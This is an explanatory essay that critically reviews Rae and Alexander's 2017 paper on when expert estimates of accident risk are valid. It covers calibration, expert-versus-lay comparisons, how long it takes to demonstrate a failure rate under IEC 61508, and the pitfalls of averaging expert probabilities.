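# Rae and Alexander on when expert judgements of safety risk are valid

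## What the paper asks and what it means by a valid judgement

Safety risk assessment means estimating how likely a system is to injure or kill people, and how many. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works, railways and aircraft commission these estimates, and regulators compare them with limits on acceptable risk. When a harm is common, analysts can work from counts of past cases, as they do when they forecast next year's deaths from a disease using recent figures. Major accidents are too rare for that, so analysts ask people who know the system how probable an accident is and use the answers as data. A structured procedure for getting these answers is called expert elicitation.

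In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) ask how far to trust expert judgements of safety risk. Andrew Rae is an associate professor at Griffith University in Australia who, according to CICA's *Dr Drew Rae* (2025), studies the "myths, rituals and bad habits" around safety work in organisations. Rob Alexander is a senior lecturer in computer science whose interests include the safety of autonomous robots and the empirical evaluation of safety engineering methods, according to the University of York's *Rob Alexander* page.

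When accidents are rare, there is too little data to base an estimate on, and too little to check it against afterwards. Rae, Alexander and their York colleague John McDermid had made this point earlier in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), a paper on quantitative risk assessment, the practice of modelling how a system can fail and calculating the probability of an accident. Suppose an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, and the plant then runs for its forty-year life without one. They call this negligible evidence that the assessment was correct. If the true rate is one in a million years, the chance of forty years without an accident is 99.996%. If the true rate is one in a thousand years, a thousand times higher than predicted, the chance is still about 96%.

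Rae and Alexander (2017) ask two questions. What can anyone currently claim about the validity of expert estimates as data for safety risk? When, and by how much, do methods of eliciting and combining those estimates make them more valid? Validity here means how well an estimate serves its purpose. If people use the estimate as a measurement, this means how well it describes the real risk.

Rae and Alexander critically synthesise published evidence rather than running an experiment of their own. Much of the evidence comes from outside safety science, from social psychologists who study how groups decide, economists who study the mathematics of combining forecasts, and organisers of large forecasting competitions. Rae and Alexander complain that safety practitioners use little of the extensive knowledge these fields have built up about expert forecasting. They describe no systematic search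 for studies, whereas for the 2014 paper they and McDermid had searched the web with paired keywords and followed citations. The 2017 paper is therefore best read as an argument with references, and readers can fairly ask whether each reference supports the claim it is cited for.

### Marbles in a jar

Most practitioners treat estimating a risk as something like guessing the number of marbles in a jar. There is a true number, even if nobody ever counts them, and a guess can be closer to it or further away. Rae and Alexander use a jar of 250 marbles to define three terms.

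Accuracy is closeness to the true value. If the true number is above 240, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. Certainty is how narrow a range the estimator gives. Someone who is 90% sure the number is between 240 and 260 is more certain than someone who is 90% sure it is between 150 and 350. Calibration is how well an estimator's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An estimator who gives many 90% ranges is overconfident if only 70% of them contain the true number, and underconfident if 99% do. In Rae and Alexander's scheme, more certainty is better only if the estimate is also well calibrated.

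A single estimate cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, because one range either contains the true number or misses it. To test someone's calibration about major accidents, an investigator would need to compare many of that person's estimates with what actually happened. Major accidents are too rare to provide enough outcomes for this comparison. Much of the later argument is about whether a record on another kind of question can be used instead.

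### Whose standard applies

The jar comparison assumes that there are marbles to count, just as the realist view assumes that risk is an objective quantity. On that view, the likelihood of an event becomes its frequency once the future has arrived, and estimates can be right or wrong. On the constructivist view, a risk assessment records and explains people's judgements and does not measure an independent quantity. This view draws on what Rae and Alexander call the phenomenological tradition, which holds that even if objective risk exists as an abstract idea, nobody can separate it from people's experience of it. In a 1999 passage quoted in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, wrote that social scientists had changed the meaning of risk from "something real and physical" to "something constructed out of history". A constructivist judges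 an assessment by whether its makers justified their choices, rather than by how close it comes to a true number.

Few people hold either view in its pure form, and Rae and Alexander don't try to settle the matter. They judge a risk assessment by the standard its users assume, a principle they call pragmatic validity. Accuracy is the wrong test if the makers of an assessment only want to explain how they reached a decision. But if they use the estimate to decide what further safety measures to take, they are treating it as a description of something real, and it has to describe that thing well.

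Practitioners often answer critics by saying that the critics have a naive idea of risk, and the argument then turns to philosophy. That reply doesn't work here, because the critics are using the practitioners' own idea of risk. If an analyst tells a regulator that a plant meets its target and someone asks for evidence that the number is accurate, the analyst cannot reply that it merely recorded a discussion.

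The approach grew out of two earlier papers. In *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) worked out what properties an assessment must have from how engineers and regulators use its output. They found that researchers could test for those properties but that good evidence did not yet exist. In the 2014 paper, Rae and colleagues show how the use of an estimate determines how accurate it must be. Suppose an aircraft system is required to develop dangerous faults less than once per million flight hours, and analysts estimate a rate of 0.8. The system passes on that estimate, but the pass is correct only if the true rate is no more than 25% above it.

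Real assessments fall far short of that. Rae and colleagues cite benchmark exercises in which several teams received the same source data and estimated the likelihood of the same event, civilian deaths from a gas release. The answers commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the worst case by a factor of a million. When two estimates of one quantity differ by a factor of a thousand, at least one is wrong by a factor of thirty or more, so the exercises can refute a claim of accuracy even though nobody knows the right answer. They are weaker evidence about judgement, because the teams could choose their own methods and the spread mixes differences of method with differences of opinion. Either kind of difference could still make the estimate unreliable for a regulator who sees only one team's number.

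Rae and colleagues concluded that the claim of real-world accuracy was false for quantitative risk assessment in general, and that nobody had shown that it improves safety more than similar work without numbers. They still believed that the practice, done well, "probably helps people design safer systems", but they objected to what people claim for the numbers. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (2017), a review that Rae and Alexander cite for their principle, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers also ask what claims people make about such analyses and what evidence supports them.

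Rae and Alexander hold that anyone who uses an estimate to decide on safety measures is treating risk as real and objective. This step in their principle of pragmatic validity is open to dispute, because people also act on probabilities that they regard as only their own degrees of belief. The 2014 paper mentions a standard of this sort from the risk researchers Aven and Heide, on which a probability is valid if it adequately describes the assessor's uncertainty. An honest assessor who knows very little could meet that standard with a number far from the truth. A regulator who has to say whether a plant's risk is below a fixed limit needs more than that, and the principle is strongest in such cases. The demand for accuracy is weaker where an estimate only helps a team decide which hazard to look at first.

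### Two kinds of expert and four assumptions

"Expert" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a person whose judgement gets extra weight because of qualifications, experience and other signs of authority, or a person who makes especially accurate forecasts. An organisation can identify the first kind of expert from a CV, but it needs a scored record of forecasts to identify the second, and hardly anyone has such a record for major accidents.

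A constructivist could accept the first meaning of expertise, authority, without the second. Someone who takes the realist view and also gives experts extra weight must hold that the people with authority also make estimates that are more accurate, more certain or better calibrated. Rae and Alexander's opening examples are a panel of government risk experts who declare a nuclear waste plant safe, an international community of climate scientists, and an engineer who warns people off a bridge because of a calculation. All of them have authority, but they may well differ in whether their estimates are better in these ways.

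Rae and Alexander find four assumptions in the way people now ask experts for risk estimates:

1. Actual risk is real and objective.
2. Individual estimates perform better or worse in accuracy, certainty and calibration, measured against the actual risk.
3. Expert estimates perform better than other people's.
4. Sophisticated techniques for eliciting and combining estimates improve the experts' performance.

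Rae and Alexander grant the first two, as pragmatic validity requires, and test the last two against the evidence. They conclude that neither of the last two can be supported.

The fourth assumption provoked the paper. Safety journals carry a growing number of studies in which researchers collect specialists' opinions, run them through an elaborate algorithm, and publish the output as a finding about the world. Rae and Alexander give examples of such findings: that certain companies are safer than others, that some locations are more dangerous than others, that the risks to cargo ships fall in a particular order, that human factors contribute more to coal mining accidents than other safety issues do, or that a safety management system has improved. "Frankly, we would like this researcher behaviour to stop," they write. They give no references for these examples because they did not want to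 shame individual authors. That is kind, but it means readers cannot check whether the original studies hedged their claims.

### Apparent validity and probative blindness

Rae and Alexander worry that such methods may waste effort and also make estimates look more trustworthy than they are. They separate an estimate's apparent validity, meaning how trustworthy it looks, from its actual validity. Calling in experts, then more experts, then adding a formal procedure and an algorithm makes the result look better at each step, but each step also takes time and money. They want any method that adds time, expense and apparent validity to be justified by a matching rise in actual validity.

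Rae and Alexander argue that elaborate processing can even make matters worse because it hides the effects of modelling assumptions, which are easy to see in a plain average of five opinions but hard to see after several transformations. The experts themselves may no longer recognise what the analyst has done with their views, and the decision maker may lose sight of the basic problem that the experts were asked a question beyond their expertise. This is plausible, but Rae and Alexander cite no study that measured how much extra confidence the processing creates. Their closest evidence is a 2016 paper by Wang, which claimed as a benefit of one such technique that managers "feel more confident".

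They connect this gap to an idea from a companion paper, *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017). They use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. "Probative" means serving to prove. An inspection has probative value if a dangerous plant would probably fail it. If safe and dangerous plants pass alike, a pass carries no information, though everyone may feel reassured. The companion paper identifies historical instances and reports that the phenomenon appears both in hindsight analysis of accidents and in everyday safety work. Alexander's list of publications includes a first conference paper on the idea from October 2014.

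An organisation may have some belief about how dangerous its plant is and commission an expert assessment, which uses an impressive method to produce a low risk estimate. If the estimate would have been just as low for a more dangerous plant, the organisation has learned nothing, yet it now has a reason to stop looking for danger. Rae and Alexander link this failure to update beliefs with well-known theories of how accidents develop, in which an organisation drifts into danger or a disaster incubates unnoticed. Rae and Provan (2019) take the idea further in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, arguing that the activities organisations carry out in the name of safety are primarily a performance, which may or may not help to prevent injury.

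A method is probatively blind only if it cannot tell what is safe from what is dangerous. A lack of proof that it works does not establish this, because an untested method might still track the real risk to some degree. Rae and Alexander sometimes move rather quickly from the lack of proof to the conclusion that a method is blind.

### Different wordings of the result

Rae and Alexander make the same shift when they state their conclusions. In the abstract, they accept that an expert's opinion may deserve extra weight, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms", that is, where an expert knows how one thing leads to another within a limited system. They add that appropriate elicitation techniques, including combining judgements from several experts, improve expert judgements. They find no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated processing work better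 than simple combination.

Rae and Alexander are much blunter in the highlights, the one-line findings that accompany the abstract. They write that expert estimates of risk "do not have superior accuracy" and that methods of combining them "do not improve validity".

As written, the abstract and the highlight contradict each other about combining forecasts. The body of the paper supports the abstract. It says that combining forecasts will almost always produce a better one, and that a simple average is enough to get the improvement. The highlight is consistent with this only if "methods" means elaborate methods.

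The highlight about individual experts reads as though someone had compared experts with other people and found them no more accurate. Rae and Alexander claim less in their closing section. They say some individuals may well be better at forecasting risk, but only past performance could identify them, and there is too little past data on rare, severe events to judge by. So nobody can show that an expert is better at forecasting such events, and whether the expert is better remains open. They also say that everyone should pay attention to experts, and that agreement among domain experts (people with deep knowledge of the subject) about causes should form an important part of planning. They object to using expert estimates as "truth-engines" that measure risk as an objective quantity.

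The blunt claim that experts are no more accurate than other people would need support from studies that scored both groups on the same risks against known outcomes and found no expert advantage. The milder claim needs evidence that experts do better only where they understand the mechanism. If the claim about combining judgements is right, a simple average should be more accurate than the typical single expert, and elaborate processing should not improve on that average.

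## When an expert's estimate deserves extra weight

Rae and Alexander see three ways an expert could forecast risk better than other people. The expert may have private information, meaning data or experience that outsiders lack. The expert may understand the causes of the outcome, as a civil engineer knows both how strong steel is and how to calculate whether a bridge will hold. Or the expert may be good at forecasting on any subject.

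Private information and forecasting skill help when past data contain patterns that reliably predict the future but are hard to see. Understanding causes can also help in new situations, as long as the causal model has some predictive power. All of these advantages are hard to apply to major accidents, because there are few past cases and the causes often involve management and human behaviour as well as engineering.

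### Private information

Rae and Alexander take up the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's suggestion that experts' advantage lies in what they know rather than how they think. The best-known evidence is a study Fischhoff ran with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, published in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They asked 15 experts and three groups of lay people to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from handguns to spray cans. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest from there, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. For the 25 items with estimates of annual deaths, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups, according to a review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*.

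The experts' apparently large advantage may arise because they and the lay people were answering different questions. The instructions asked about "risk", which the experts seem to have read as deaths per year. The researchers could predict the ratings of two lay groups almost perfectly from how much people dreaded each hazard, how lethal they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. Lay people may have had a fair idea of the death toll and still rated nuclear power as riskier because a disaster there could be enormous.

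It is also unclear what the experts were experts in. They included a geographer, a lawyer, an economist and a biochemist, and few people have deep knowledge of subjects as different as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The study could check their estimates against good counts of victims for handguns and commercial aviation, but its figure for nuclear power was itself an expert estimate, so on that item it measured whether experts agreed with other experts.

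Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts and lay people, including this one. The experts in the others included toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists. Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judged risk more accurately, and noted that the groups often differed in age, sex and education, which also affect how people see risk. In a later study of the millennium bug, for instance, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay people.

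Only Slovic's study had measured accuracy. The rest could show that experts gave different answers, usually lower ones, but not whose answers were better. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* offers a less flattering explanation for low answers: experts see risks much as the public does, but judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. Many of the people who supply estimates for safety assessments are responsible for managing the risks they estimate.

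Wright, Bolger and Rowe then ran a better test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk* (2002). They asked life insurance underwriters and university students directly about deaths: how likely a person is to die of a given condition, how likely someone who already has it is to die of it, and which of two conditions kills more people and by how many times. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order and overestimated the chances of dying. The students were no worse than the underwriters at direct estimates. The underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another, though both groups made these ratios too small.

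Rae and Alexander treat the underwriting study as a test under ideal conditions, since underwriters regularly see mortality data. They argue that if even underwriters barely beat students, experts on rare accidents have little hope of doing better. But in their 2009 review, Wright and colleagues infer that underwriting is hard to learn from experience. Senior staff assess trainees by how closely they match their seniors' judgements, and a bad decision may not come to light until a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. So the study shows only that experts gain little when they rarely find out whether they were right.

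*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), which Rae and Alexander do not cite, is more favourable to experts. It compared 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots, who had flown 2,412 hours on average, with 28 trainees, who had flown 55. All were men from the same military academy, which removes much of the usual difference in background. Both groups rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred. The average correlation was 0.29 for the experienced pilots and −0.04 for the trainees.

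That advantage is real but modest, perhaps partly because the pilots also considered how badly an incident could end. The record was also sparse. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 81 incidents, none of them lightning strikes, birdstrikes or electrical failures. The experienced pilots were better at ranking the incidents, but nobody asked them to estimate the probability of a crash.

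### Feedback and rare events

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. Wright and colleagues report that American forecasters' own probabilities beat the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather. These forecasters have plenty of data, state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

That last condition is easy to overlook. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a busy waiter who gives poor service to the customers he expects to tip badly. When they leave poor tips, he concludes that he guessed right. Safety engineers face a related problem. If an engineer warns that a valve is dangerous and the operator replaces it, nobody learns whether the old valve would have failed.

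Experience without attention to results isn't enough either. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet researchers found them no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands come up. In an earlier review of expert performance, Bolger and Wright found that experts did well in six studies and badly in nine. They attributed the difference to whether the task resembled the experts' normal work and whether the experts could learn it from data and feedback.

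Accidents rarely give experts daily feedback, but accident reports can partly substitute for it. After a helicopter accident in the Turkish army, a committee investigates and sends every unit a report on the causes. Thomson and colleagues argue that such reports let pilots learn about rare events, especially since the risk of, say, a hydraulic failure stays much the same for years. This is plausible for a fleet of similar aircraft, but less so for a chemical works with a unique layout. In either case, an accident report is more useful for explaining why something happened than for estimating how often it will happen.

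To estimate a frequency, an analyst needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the future one to base a probability on. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, explain why this is difficult. A broad class, such as all terrorist attacks in a year, contains many cases but may be a poor guide to a particular threat, while a narrow class fits better but contains fewer cases. Old cases mislead if the system has changed, and the worst events may be missing because they haven't happened yet.

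Rae and Alexander cite a paper by Goodwin and Wright for their claim that experts' advantage "evaporates" when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. However, the paper is a review of forecasting methods, not an experiment comparing experts with lay people. Goodwin and Wright also allow that expert judgement may outperform statistical methods when there are few comparable past cases. Their review is therefore better evidence for distrusting experts' probabilities for rare events than for thinking anyone else's would be as good.

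### How long it takes to demonstrate a failure rate

Rae and Alexander's clearest example of missing feedback is safety-critical systems. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, gives the interlocking between railway signals and points as an example of such a system. Rae and Alexander write that the failure rates in standards for these systems are too low "to ever be demonstrated", even at the lowest level, so the people who estimate the risk will never learn how accurate they were. They cite Thomas (2004), in *Engineering Judgement*, whose abstract says only that it is "impractical" to test a system for long enough.

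The standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 1 covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸. To meet a level, a system must have a rate below the upper end of that level's band.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when λt is about 3. So if a system has run for t hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/t. SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, so they need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

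| Level | Rate to stay below, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

So "ever" is wrong for SIL 1, because a hundred units in continuous use could supply the evidence in about four months. Even SIL 4 could be demonstrated for a device with a million copies in use, which would collect 300 million hours in under two weeks. The standard also has separate targets for functions that act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown. For these, SIL 1 requires failure on fewer than one in ten demands, which about 30 successful trials in a row would demonstrate.

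These figures depend on generous assumptions. The units must share a design and a software version, and somebody must record every dangerous failure, including those that hurt no one. The past hours must also resemble future use. Thomas (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, asks anyone who calls a component "proven in use" to show enough use "in the relevant operating environment". A single failure raises the bound from 3/t to about 4.7/t. A system whose true rate is exactly at the SIL 1 limit will on average fail dangerously three times in 300,000 hours, so collecting the evidence can put people at risk.

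The evidence also arrives after the decision, because a regulator has to approve the first unit before any fleet exists. At that point, much of the case rests on how the developers worked. According to the SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs*, the standard's approach implies that the development techniques recommended for each level will deliver the matching failure rate. Rae and Alexander are right that an expert who signs off such a system is mostly endorsing the design and process. But for the lower levels, and for anything in wide use, somebody could later check the estimate and tell the expert the result.

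### Knowledge of causes

Some experts can make good estimates without a long record of similar events because they know how the outcome comes about. The simplest case is a lottery. Goodwin and Wright note that any given set of numbers in the UK national lottery had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of coming up, which can be calculated without watching millions of draws. Rae and Alexander give more practical examples: short-term weather forecasts, models of fires and explosions, calculations of the load on a structure, and models of traffic and climate. In each, analysts apply scientific principles to the present state of a system to work out its future state.

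Rae and Alexander expect experts' advantage to be greatest where a few physical laws from one field settle the matter, and smallest where it is unclear what belongs in the model. Predicting the temperature in 2100 involves both kinds of question. How much the world will warm at a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions is a question about physics, and forecasts don't affect the answer. How governments will respond to climate change depends on elections, prices, wars and what other governments do, and may also change because of forecasts. A climate scientist therefore has much more authority on how much warming would follow from each possible path of emissions than on which path the world will take.

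Most accident estimates depend on both physics and human behaviour. An engineer may be able to calculate the pressure at which a tank bursts, but the chance of a burst also depends on whether staff maintain the relief valve and respond to the alarm.

Even on the physical part, experts can be far too sure of themselves. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been below 1%. Their errors were probably not independent, since all seven were judging the same clay, but this also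 means that someone who consults several engineers about one dam can't count on their errors cancelling out.

Experts can also leave out whole causes. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with some main branches missing. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full version, students who saw a shortened one should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put roughly a third of that. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a risk assessment, a forgotten cause makes the total too low, however well the experts judge the causes they list.

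Rae and Alexander also cite other researchers' findings that experts favour factors that already have numbers, and that they sometimes give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. They mention the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who argued in 1985 that a little knowledge of a field helps a forecaster but further expertise adds nothing. If he is right, a safety assessor needs someone who understands the plant, but the world's leading expert on it may forecast no better than a competent engineer.

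### General forecasting skill

The case for a general skill rests on forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) describe how their team picked the best performers each year and put them in elite groups. These were the top 2% after the first year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. They stayed highly accurate for two years, across hundreds of questions. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

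The forecasters' track record is much better evidence than a job title, because nobody knew the answers when they gave their probabilities. But it doesn't isolate talent, because the superforecasters also had committed teammates who shared news and questioned one another. Mellers and colleagues describe them as "partly discovered and partly created".

Rae and Alexander object that most of the tournament's questions concerned politics and current affairs, so the winners may have won because they knew more about those subjects. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another study of the tournament's forecasters, partly supports this objection, since it lists political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy. But it also lists cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training in probability, time spent on each question and how often people updated their forecasts, so political knowledge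 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A greater difficulty for safety is that a good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster answers 200 questions about unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a thousand. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Someone who confuses the two probabilities could easily keep a spotless record, yet an error of that size would determine whether a plant was judged to meet its safety target.

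### Disagreement and missing evidence

Most of the expert-lay studies did not measure accuracy, so Rae and Alexander look for indirect evidence. They argue that experts' disagreement with one another strongly suggests that they were not accurate, because judgements must be reliable to be accurate. This is true up to a point, since widely different values for one quantity, as in the gas-release exercises, cannot all be accurate. But one of them may still be right, and the average may be close. Some of the disagreement may also come from an ambiguous question, as with the word "risk" in Slovic's study.

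Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that lay people would do better. People can agree because they share a source of error. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, lay people's estimates of how often various causes kill correlated at about 0.70 with the number of such deaths reported in newspapers. Those newspapers ran three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. A group of newspaper readers might therefore agree closely and still be wrong.

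Rae and Alexander have less support for their statement that, where there are too few past events to go on, experts' estimates are "no better than lay predictions". They infer this from a lack of evidence that experts are better, but a failure to find an advantage counts against it only if the studies could have found one. Most of the nine comparisons could not. Those that did measure accuracy all favour the more experienced group, strongly but unreliably in Slovic's study, slightly among the underwriters, and modestly among the pilots. None of them tested probabilities of major accidents. Wright and colleagues say, more carefully, that differences in accuracy between experts and lay people cannot be assumed.

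Rae and Alexander could answer that anyone who wants a regulator to rely on an expert's estimate should have to show that it is good. That is a fair reason to refuse the estimate as proof that a plant meets its target, but not to treat a random member of the public as an equally good source. When an organisation has to act on somebody's estimate, an expert's advantage is worth having even if it is small and uncertain.

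### Where the extra weight belongs

An expert's estimate deserves extra weight when the outcome follows from causes the expert understands and it is reasonably clear what a model of it has to include. It also does when the expert has relevant data that others lack, or has made many similar judgements and learned how they turned out. A forecaster without special knowledge needs a scored record on similar questions, with probabilities in a similar range. For most major accidents, no single person meets any of these conditions for the whole question, but different people may meet them for parts of it.

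In the tank example, the engineer's estimate of the bursting pressure should count for more than an outsider's, though the embankment test suggests widening the range around it. Maintenance staff may know how often relief valves of that type have stuck, and their estimate deserves a lot of weight if it covers enough valves in similar service. There may be no physical law or useful record for estimating the chance that a tired operator ignores the alarm on the same night, and a senior job title does little to improve the guess. If an analyst multiplies the three estimates together, the result is no more reliable than that guess.

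## Whether better questions and more experts improve the estimate

If an accident estimate rests on a guess about a tired operator, an organisation can try to improve the guess by wording the question more carefully, training the expert, splitting the problem into parts or asking more people. Rae and Alexander separate an expert's knowledge of a subject from the skill of expressing it as a probability. Careful questioning mostly helps with that skill, so an expert who has no idea how often operators ignore alarms still won't know after a well-designed interview.

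### Wording, training and splitting the problem

The way an analyst presents a problem can steer the answer, an effect called framing. If a briefing describes operator error at length and mechanical failure in one sentence, experts tend to attribute more of the risk to operator error. The lack of detail about mechanical failure should only make them less sure how much risk it poses. Rae and Alexander suggest letting experts look up information for themselves.

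Anchoring is the habit of starting from a number already in mind and adjusting it too little. Someone who has just estimated the hourly risk of dying in a car will probably put the risk on a motorbike too close to that figure. The usual remedy is to ask for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) also recommend this in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, but for the probability of a one-off event they call the benefit a sensible intuition that nobody has tested enough.

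Rae and Alexander cite evidence that practice questions with feedback reduce systematic errors and overconfidence. But Hanea and colleagues know of no formal studies, apart from some on undergraduates, showing that training and feedback work in structured elicitation.

Vague wording is easier to fix. Two experts who both choose "medium likelihood" may mean quite different probabilities, so an analyst who wants to compare their answers should ask for numbers.

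Splitting a problem into parts lets a different specialist answer each one, and errors in the parts may partly cancel. Suppose an analyst multiplies three estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about seven. Splitting the problem then helps only if a direct guess at the whole would have been off by more than that. But if all three experts are too optimistic by a factor of three, the product will be 27 times too low.

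Rae and Alexander describe the evidence on splitting a question into parts as mixed. They point out that the split itself may be wrong, and that people who understand causes are useful largely because they know how the parts fit together. An analyst who gives them a finished diagram and asks for numbers wastes that knowledge. Splitting makes more sense when the information is spread among different people, such as maintenance staff who know how often relief valves stick.

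### When discussion helps

When a problem, such as a crossword clue, has an answer that is obvious once somebody says it, one person who gets it can convince the whole group. Estimating risk is more like guessing a celebrity's age, where someone with the wrong answer may be just as persuasive as someone with the right one.

Discussion can still expose a mistake in reasoning or bring out a fact that only one person knew, but it can also lead a group to adopt the view of its most confident member. Rae and Alexander cite research in which following the most confident member worked well when most people knew the answer, but when most were wrong, the least confident person was more likely to be right. Nobody can tell beforehand which case applies. Discussion is even less reliable on questions of probability, where wrong arguments can be more persuasive than right ones, as often happens with the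 Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show.

A common compromise is to collect private estimates, let the experts discuss their reasons, and then collect private estimates again. Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, using 150 participants over four years of the US intelligence forecasting tournament. Most of those who changed their estimates moved closer to the actual outcome. But there was no control group that answered twice without discussion, and a second attempt alone can improve an estimate. People who commented and shared more sources also had better scores, though they may just have been more diligent forecasters.

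### What an average can and cannot do

Averaging doesn't require the experts to discuss their estimates. It reduces error when the true value lies between different people's estimates, which is called bracketing. In the earlier example of a jar of 250 marbles, guesses of 230 and 260 are off by 20 and 10, a mean error of 15, but their average of 245 is off by only 5. Averaging doesn't help if the guesses are 260 and 280, because both are too high. They are off by 10 and 30, a mean error of 20, and their average of 270 is also off by 20.

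Averaging still does no worse than picking one of the two people at random. This is the core of Rae and Alexander's case for combining estimates, and it is mathematically sound. Picking the person who guessed 260 would have been better, but an organisation rarely knows whose estimate is best. They also cite Clemen's 1989 review of the experimental literature, in which combining forecasts always improved them and often beat the best individual. But averaging can't remove an error that the whole panel shares, and the engineers in the embankment test may have shared one.

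The marbles also hide a difficulty that matters a great deal for rare accidents. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of an explosion at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. There are several ways to average these:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the three, divide by three) | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Median (take the middle one) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three, take the cube root) | 1 in 100,000 |

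The arithmetic mean is about 34 times as high as the other two. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the plant fails on the arithmetic mean and passes on the others. The arithmetic mean comes almost entirely from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If the most optimistic expert had said 1 in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 1 in a million.

Which average is right depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has a one-third chance of having the correct probability, the arithmetic mean gives the overall chance of an explosion. If all three estimates are noisy measurements of one quantity, equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the median or the geometric mean is more natural. For major accidents, there is little data to support one view of the experts' errors over another.

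Martini and Sprenger's *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (2015) reviews proofs that no method of averaging probabilities has every property one would want. Suppose two engineers agree that two pumps fail independently. One puts each pump's chance of failure at 10% and the other at 30%, so they put the chance of both failing at 1% and 9%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 5%. But their mean for a single pump is 20%, and two independent pumps at 20% would both fail only 4% of the time. The averaged opinion therefore contradicts the engineers' shared belief that the pumps fail independently. Arithmetic averaging also gives different results depending on whether the experts account for new evidence before or after the averaging. Geometric averaging avoids this second problem but has others.

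So "simple averaging" leaves a choice open, and Rae and Alexander don't say how to make it for very small probabilities. They also mention Baron and colleagues, who found that averaged probabilities match reality better after a formula moves them closer to 0% or 100%. This is hard to reconcile with Rae and Alexander's conclusion that a simple average captures the whole benefit. Applying the formula to safety would also be risky, because it would make a low estimate of danger even lower.

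In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, gives more reason for doubt. He took 40 expert panels that had answered 586 questions with known answers, and averaged the experts' median estimates for each question. The averages were barely better than the estimates of an expert picked at random. The experts' errors had fat tails, meaning that very large errors kept occurring.

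For example, suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 50, 80 and 10,000. A guess picked at random is off by 3,323 on average, and the mean of the three is off by 3,277. Averaging barely reduces the error, even though the guesses fall on both sides of the true value, because one of them is far too high. Accident probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, so they are more like these guesses than like marble counts. However, Cooke's measure is also very sensitive to a few huge misses, so it doesn't show that averaging fails on a typical question.

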